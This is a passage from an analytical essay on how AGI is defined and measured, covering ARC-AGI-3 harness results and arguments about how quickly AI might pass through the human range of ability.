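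The drawback is that the score can't measure ability above human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, where the tests go no further than competition problems for school pupils, undergraduate probability and multivariate calculus. The model that Alpöge used for his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis could get no more than the same ten points. The cap can apply even below the level of a well-read person, because a system that is proficient in two of the three sciences tested gets full marks for science, and learning the third doesn't raise its score.

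If a system reached human level in its last domain in March and was far above it in every domain by June, it would score 100% in both months. So we can use the AGI score to tell when AGI arrived, but not how long the system then took to become a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and have no score for it.

Other scales don't stop at human level. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) 155 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. These scores don't show where a person would fall on the index, so they can't show when AI reaches human level.

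Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, propose an intermediate approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They would give the same tests to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats in each domain, without combining the results into a single score. This scale would clearly distinguish a system at the median from one at the 99th percentile, so it would show much of the passage through the human range. However, it would top out once a system beat everyone in the sample.

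### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary together in people, but the pattern may be different in machines. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for AI, and that AI systems have cognitive processes that people lack. They still base their framework on human psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the same choice by pointing out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

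In people, scores on puzzles like Raven's strongly predict scores on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that this holds for AI. They treat Raven's puzzles only as a test of abstract reasoning, and they give all ten domains equal weight because they don't know which matter most in a machine. This is a good answer to the charge that they have carried over human correlations, but it doesn't show that the list contains the right abilities.

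Burnell and colleagues have a quite different list of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They include knowledge of the world in memory and don't treat mathematics as a separate faculty. They would measure speed but not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5 would have different profiles under the two lists even if everyone agreed on how well it did at each task.

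Equal weights are also less neutral than they sound, because the overall score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one domain, GPT-5's average would fall from 57% to 47%. If speed didn't count, it would rise to 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, but they chose equal ones to reward breadth.

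Todd suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough, because some important abilities are hard to test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definitions, rates this definition highly for its precise reference group and its basis in established tests. But it criticises the definition for not stating whether a system must also perform well without being prompted. A system might answer every question correctly and still be unable to run a project on its own.

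The opposite worry is that requiring 100% is too strict. Taken literally, the requirement means that a system with no sense of rhythm isn't AGI, since rhythm is worth one point. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some powerful kinds of AI, including one that could do all AI research without people, to arrive before or after AGI.

### Whether tools can stand in for memory

People make up for poor memories with notebooks, and AI systems can do something similar. A developer can put a whole codebase into a model's input, or connect the model to a search engine to look up facts. If the system then does the job, it may not seem to matter that the model itself hasn't stored the information.

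Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think the workarounds give a false impression of generality. They argue that very long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A search engine retrieves facts, but it doesn't give the system a lasting memory of its own experience with a particular person or project. They would accept an added memory module, such as one that continually adjusts the model's weights.

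Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may not be able to separate the model from its tools, and a score for the model alone wouldn't describe what people use. They admit one drawback is that the same model would seem more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

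The argument about cost and scale depends on how well the workarounds perform, so it would lose its force if they improved. A system that kept good notes and consulted them reliably for months could pass the story test and most of the other tests in that domain. The rules turn off "external tools" and give internet search as the example, but they don't specify whether a file of notes that the system writes for itself is external. For a model otherwise like GPT-5, allowing such notes could raise the average by up to ten points and the coherence score by far more.

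## Definitions based on learning, and what the ARC-AGI tests showed

Hendrycks and colleagues built their scale from human tests, so it stops at human level. Other researchers base their definitions on the ability to achieve goals or to learn new tasks. A system can have these abilities to any degree, so human level is one point among many on their scales.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They collected experts' definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then expressed mathematically.

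Their formula treats every task as a game between an agent and an environment. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason that animal trainers do: the tester can't assume that the agent would understand an explanation of its goal. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

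- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. Σ_μ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
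- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The weights strongly affect the score. Suppose the shortest description of a simple game takes 5 bits and that of a more complex game takes 20. Their weights are then 1/32 and about one in a million. A specialist that plays the complex game perfectly and earns nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. A mediocre learner that collects half the available reward in the simple game scores about 0.016, roughly 16,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter cite Deep Blue as a real specialist that would score very low.

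They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and a different weighting could rank the same agents differently. A different programming language could also change the ranking, since K depends on the language. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the language problem but expect it to be minor for highly intelligent machines.

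Nobody can compute Υ exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to know that no shorter program describes the environment, but some shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value but can never determine it exactly. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by generating random programs, using them as environments, and weighting the agent's results by the length of each program.

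The formula doesn't include any reference to people. Agents that act at random score near the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward, scores highest, but no computer could run it. A person would score somewhere in between. Legg and Hutter don't know where, but they suggest that a person's score may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

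Υ is a poor guide to when AGI, in the usual sense, has arrived, because it weights simple environments so heavily that a machine might outscore people and still be unable to do any human job.

### Chollet's definition

The formula also scores an agent the same whether it learned its skills or its designers built them in. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this difference is crucial. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that it is a mistake to measure skill alone, because a developer can get a program to almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. That skill is then weak evidence of how the program would handle a new task.

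Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks, a system's intelligence is roughly the average, over a range of tasks, of

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The difficulty of generalising depends on how far new situations differ from those the system has already seen, and it is zero if memorised answers are enough. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A program that needed only ten hands would be more intelligent still, even if no person could learn that fast. Chollet expresses these quantities in terms of program length, so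 nobody can compute them exactly either.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. An experienced doctor who learns new skills slowly may still be the best person to consult.

A definition of AGI needs a threshold as well as a scale, and the threshold here is again set by comparison with humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Human ability is a floor in this definition, so a system that learns faster than people still qualifies.

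### From puzzles to games

Chollet's 2019 paper also proposed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, every "before" grid contains several shapes, and every "after" grid contains only the largest one, coloured red. According to Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, there are about a thousand puzzles, each with its own rule. They require only a few basic concepts, and each comes with only a few examples. This is meant to keep prior knowledge and experience, the two terms in Chollet's denominator, small for everyone.

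That is hard to do for a large AI model, which may have been trained on many similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concludes that the best models' reasoning was still limited by what their knowledge covered, and that this had created new forms of benchmark contamination.

Small, specialised programs can also do surprisingly well on these tests. Vakde's model, which he trained from scratch in an hour and a half, solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on public puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. Because neither program could hold a conversation, these results support the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the tests may measure aptitude for one class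 of puzzle.

After AI systems beat the first version by using far more computing power, ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the puzzles harder. In 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its competition had solved 24% of the private puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A year later, the AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark needed for the grand prize. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), her system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

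ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while the best AI model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with a person. At launch, the formula for each level was

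(human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The squaring penalises systems that find the answer by trying everything. A system that scores 63% overall could have solved every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or failed more than a third of the levels outright. The score for a level is capped at 1, the score for matching human efficiency, although Chollet's definition has no such cap.

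At launch, the human standard for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's later analysis of GPT-6 Astra used the median number of actions among players who completed a level. That standard is easier to beat than the second-best player but harder than the median of everyone who tried, because it leaves out the people who failed. ARC Prize drew the players from a pool of about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles.

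### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model the current state of the game, passes the model's moves back, and controls what the model can remember from earlier turns.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using them. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of about $19,000.

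OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

Astra's detailed results suggest that OpenAI had a point. Across reasoning settings, its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, where Astra did better with reasoning switched off than at the "low" setting. That would be strange if the Standard harness measured only the ability to work out a game, so some of the difference probably came from how well Astra's notes preserved what it had worked out.

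The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

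Results from a harness built for a particular game are much less informative. In a test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. By late July, several custom harnesses had scored 99% or more on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but developers can study those games in advance.

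The gap between the two official harnesses persisted after September. The December scores below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents, which makes harness software and claims that its own harness raised the model's score to 99.95%.

| Model | When | Same setup for all models | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
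| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | No score |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | No score |

### Whether Astra is AGI

At Astra's launch, Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra itself, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The best evidence for his view is that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says that Astra surpassed human parity by this measure.

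However, the measure counts only efficiency in actions. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that one could also count time, computing power or risk, and calls the choice of actions "opinionated". People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Even if Astra's $19,000 run had covered all 135 games, it would have cost about $140 a game.

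Besides actions in the game, Chollet's denominator includes what Astra learned in training, which may have included many games and puzzles. The human players had decades of experience too, and nobody has a good way to compare that experience with Astra's training. So the result shows that Astra, given what it already knew, could learn these unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but not that it would learn faster than a person who started with the same knowledge.

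ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the games are limited. They have fixed goals and involve no chance, unlike most problems outside a game. The foundation's definition of AGI requires the ability to learn any skill a human can, and success at 135 small games can't establish that.

The scores also don't establish whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. OpenAI reported results on a successor to that test when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. That improvement doesn't show whether either model outperforms people at most economically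 valuable work.

### Whether critics keep moving the test

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as AI systems caught up, and is now working on ARC-AGI-4. People who think AGI has arrived may see this as the habit Hofstadter described of redefining intelligence whenever a machine seems to have it.

Legg and Hutter answered this well in 2007 with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians can't test a sequence of numbers for every possible pattern, so a sequence that passes all their tests may still not be random. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed every one. So mathematicians keep the definition and look for better tests. ARC Prize can make the same defence, since Chollet's basic idea of intelligence has stayed the same while the tests have changed.

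But a critic could use that defence to dismiss any result. To tell whether the test is poor or the critic is stubborn, we need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the machine.

Some of the evidence comes from what else the machine can do. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers stepped in. The evidence therefore favours the view that chess was a poor test.

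ARC-AGI-3 provided similar evidence against the older puzzles. When it came out, leading models could easily pass existing tests, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, yet they scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could solve. OpenAI's experiment with memory settings weakens this evidence, because the harness may have caused some of that gap. The harness probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would still leave it below 25%.

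When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra passed it, the organization said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Semafor reported that Chollet had also said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. When the scores did rise, ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and admitted that it had expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between humans and AI. This response suggests that ARC Prize wasn't determined to deny progress. Still, if passing a test can't establish AGI, the test is more useful for showing that a system falls short.

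A better experiment would give a model and ordinary people several new kinds of task that the developers hadn't seen when they finished training the model. If most people learned the tasks easily and the model didn't, the model would fall short of human level, whatever tests it had passed before. If critics could find only tasks that most people failed too, they could no longer cite the model's failures as evidence that it was below the level of a typical person.

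ARC-AGI-4 may have this problem. ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require new ideas rather than known ones. The foundation hasn't published human results for it. If most people can't do the tasks, a model that fails them could still learn everything a typical person can. Whether such a model counts as AGI would depend on whether "any skill a human can" means a typical human or the most inventive one.

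## The argument that AI will pass human level quickly

The gap between a typical person and the most inventive one also matters for how long AI will stay within the human range. Many writers expect AI to cross that gap quickly, though few of them set out the whole argument in one place. Their work supplies five premises:

1. Human abilities fill only a narrow part of the range of possible abilities. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, mentions a comparison that both Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use: next to a mouse, Einstein and the village idiot have very similar minds.
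2. The best human performance isn't a limit. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine assumed this. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, according to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.
3. Developers can copy machines, speed them up and enlarge them. Yudkowsky based an essay in 1996 on speeding them up, and Bostrom adds that one could run them on more hardware.
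4. Progress doesn't slow down when AI reaches human level. Bostrom argues that the difficulty of each further improvement could stay low for a long time.
5. AI may speed up AI research. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines. Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

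If all of these are true, AI will probably pass through the human range quickly. According to Goertzel, Bostrom thinks the gap between human-level AI and radically superhuman AI is more likely to last years than decades. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says even the more gradual scenarios take "years, not centuries".

The conclusion doesn't depend on every premise. If the range of human ability is narrow enough, steady progress would take AI through it quickly even if AI never helped with AI research.

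But the argument works only if the human range is narrow compared with AI's yearly progress. AISafety.info compares human intelligence to human size, which covers only a tiny part of the range of sizes in the universe, and infers that AI would probably "zoom past that window quickly". This doesn't follow from the narrowness of the range alone. A glacier that advances one metre a year takes two years to cover two metres, however small two metres is compared with the universe.

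Copying an AI also increases how much work it can do, but not necessarily how well it does it. A thousand copies of a mediocre translator would finish a library sooner, but the translations would still be mediocre. Copies would help AI progress from below human level to above it mainly if they could do AI research.

### How to calculate the time

Suppose that a single number can describe ability, which is doubtful but makes the argument easier to test. Let W be the width of the human range, and let r be AI's progress per year, in the same units, when it enters the range. If progress continues at that rate, the time AI spends in the range is

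T = W/r

If the rate grows continuously at g per year, AI covers a distance of (r/g)(e^(gt) − 1) in t years. Setting this equal to W and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gW/r)

If the rate decays at d per year, AI covers (r/d)(1 − e^(−dt)) in t years, so

T = −(1/d) ln(1 − dW/r)

The last formula gives a finite time only when dW is less than r. AI's total progress always stays below r/d, so it never reaches the top of a range of width r/d or more.

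The table gives the time in the range for an invented AI system that enters it at a rate of 3 units a year.

| Trend in the rate | Range 8 units wide | Range 80 units wide |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at 0.5 per year | 1.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Constant | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Decays at 0.25 per year | 4.4 years | Never reaches the top |
| Decays at 0.4 per year | Never reaches the top | Never reaches the top |

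With a decay of 0.4, the rate falls by about a third each year, and the system stops half a unit short of the top of the narrower range. At a constant rate, a range ten times as wide takes ten times as long to cross, but if the rate grows at 0.5 a year, it takes only about three times as long. So whether AI passes human level quickly depends on how wide the human range is and on whether progress speeds up or slows down within it.

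Some versions of the argument assume faster growth than any row of the table. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Goertzel quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. If AI systems do that work, each doubling lets them finish the next one in half the time. The first doubling after human level takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking and that no step takes a fixed amount of calendar time, as building a chip factory might. Yudkowsky's numbers pointed to 2021, and he has since repudiated parts of the essay.

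Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, allows for both faster and slower growth:

rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the machine does its own design work, optimisation power might be proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence would then grow exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

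Bostrom also considers the case where recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the machine's intelligence. Intelligence would then grow hyperbolically, reaching infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's example, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### An example with METR's time horizons

To use the formulas on real systems, we need a measure of AI ability that has followed a fairly steady trend. METR's time horizon is probably the best known such measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% predicted chance of success. METR's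 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure reflects how hard the tasks are rather than how long GPT-5 can work, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Increasing AI models' time horizon from 8 hours, about one working day, to 2,000 hours, about one working year, would take about eight doublings, since 2,000 is 250 times 8. METR has published several estimates of the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the pace may have increased to a doubling every four months in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since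 2024 at 89 days.

| Doubling time | Time from 8 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.9 years |
| 4 months | 2.7 years |
| 207 days (about 7 months) | 4.5 years |

Doubling every four months means doubling three times a year, so the results for the invented system in an 8-unit range apply here too. If the pace fell by a third each year, the time horizon would level off at about 1,450 hours, short of 2,000.

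These figures illustrate the formula, not a forecast. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so only the first of the eight doublings is within the range it can measure well. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The 89-day estimate also predates March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

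The steady rate is also an assumption. METR found that an exponential curve, which doubles at a constant rate, fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. However, METR points out that the first part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and that small differences in the data can greatly change the estimate of where it levels off. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is some evidence against a stall in the near future, but we would also expect it early in an S-curve.

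Task length is also a poor measure of where a model falls within the range of human ability. An ordinary engineer can work on one project for a year, so a 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't show that a model had passed the best engineers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work depends on knowledge of a particular project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to work a new hire could do in two hours.

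METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model's horizon in one field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, and both double every four months, that field is more than two years behind software. An AI could pass the 2,000-hour mark in software long before it could do most jobs.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

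The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating pace until it exceeds people by orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects that advocates of the hypothesis haven't justified their assumptions about what happens next.

He begins with how much growth the hypothesis requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, and many writers on the subject imagine faster growth. Rapid growth often doesn't last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied it would be infinite by 2026.

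Research also tends to get harder as people make the easier discoveries. Each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteenfold, and they kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years by spending far more on research.

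Thorstad uses this history to argue against Bostrom. Bostrom supported hyperbolic growth by supposing that AI's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean improvements were getting easier. Hardware did improve at roughly that pace, but the effort behind it was not constant. Improvements were getting harder, so on Bostrom's own model the evidence points to much slower growth.

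Chalmers supported his claim about proportionate increases in design ability with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference between Turing and an average person may be small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when researchers hadn't yet used up the easy discoveries. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so the two abilities don't reliably go together.

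Bottlenecks could slow AI's progress too. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Some obstacles are physical. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and building factories and power supplies takes time.

Finally, Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits has grown by a factor of about 33 million since 1972, but few people would say that computers are 33 million times as intelligent.

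I find this argument persuasive against Bostrom's hyperbolic model and against the assumption that growth must continue over many orders of magnitude. It is much less persuasive against the claim that AI will pass through the human range quickly, which depends on neither. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If AI needs only a few years at the current rate of progress to get from the level of a typical professional to that of the best one, it could do so before diminishing returns had much effect.

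The history of computer chips can even support this reply. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, but chips kept improving at a fairly steady rate for four decades because companies put more effort into research. In the formula, r depends on both the effort put into research and its difficulty. Thorstad calls such increases in effort unsustainable, and he is probably right over the long run, but they would need to continue for only a few years for AI to cross a narrow human range.

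Linear improvement may be enough too. In chess ratings, a given difference in points implies the same expected result whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A program that gains a fixed number of points each year therefore passes through the human range in W/r years, where W is the width of that range in points and r is the yearly gain.

Thorstad's objections are stronger if the level AI has to reach is far above the best human, as it is in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. The distance from human level to that point could be closer to the 80-unit range than the 8-unit one, and even a modest slowdown could keep AI from reaching it.

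In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham are less sceptical than Thorstad about rapid acceleration, although they weren't responding to him. They consider several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data and computing power, and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Thorstad could accept that, because he thinks a claim as extraordinary as the singularity hypothesis needs strong positive evidence, not just a failure to rule it out.

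### Whether AI can make its own progress accelerate

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might not happen even if machines did all the research. Better AI helps find better algorithms, which produce better AI, but each round may yield less than the one before.

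They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Leaving the economic effects of AI aside, their condition is

a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research. It compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.
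- b is how much more effective research becomes when AI becomes more capable.
- c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set a to 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and estimate c at about 6.5. So b has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

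To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies didn't conclusively show that AI made engineers any faster. Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

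Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the gain per point would be only about 4%. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the most recent models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

The threshold itself could easily be wrong. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of one stage of training, but the paper also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency across the whole process grows tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, a is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold is higher if research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes. That is also plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing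 power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI progress might not slow down even if it misses the threshold for a self-sustaining feedback loop, because other inputs are growing too. The computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If that continues, AI might cross the human range at a steady or even rising rate without the loop. The loop matters more if the supply of chips, electricity or money grows more slowly.

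### Evidence from inside the AI companies

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 on any of the measured work. Anthropic was already running copies on a large scale, with about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

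One obvious weakness of the index is that Anthropic relied on its own AI to judge how much that AI was doing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

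The 26% also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the research goes. If those tasks used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Claude's help with other tasks could increase the speedup, since Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Time spent checking Claude's output would reduce it.

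Evidence about speed is weaker. In a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. Staff could still have become much more productive at their own tasks if other parts of the process hold the research back. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become a constraint at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but progress hasn't necessarily increased by the same amount.

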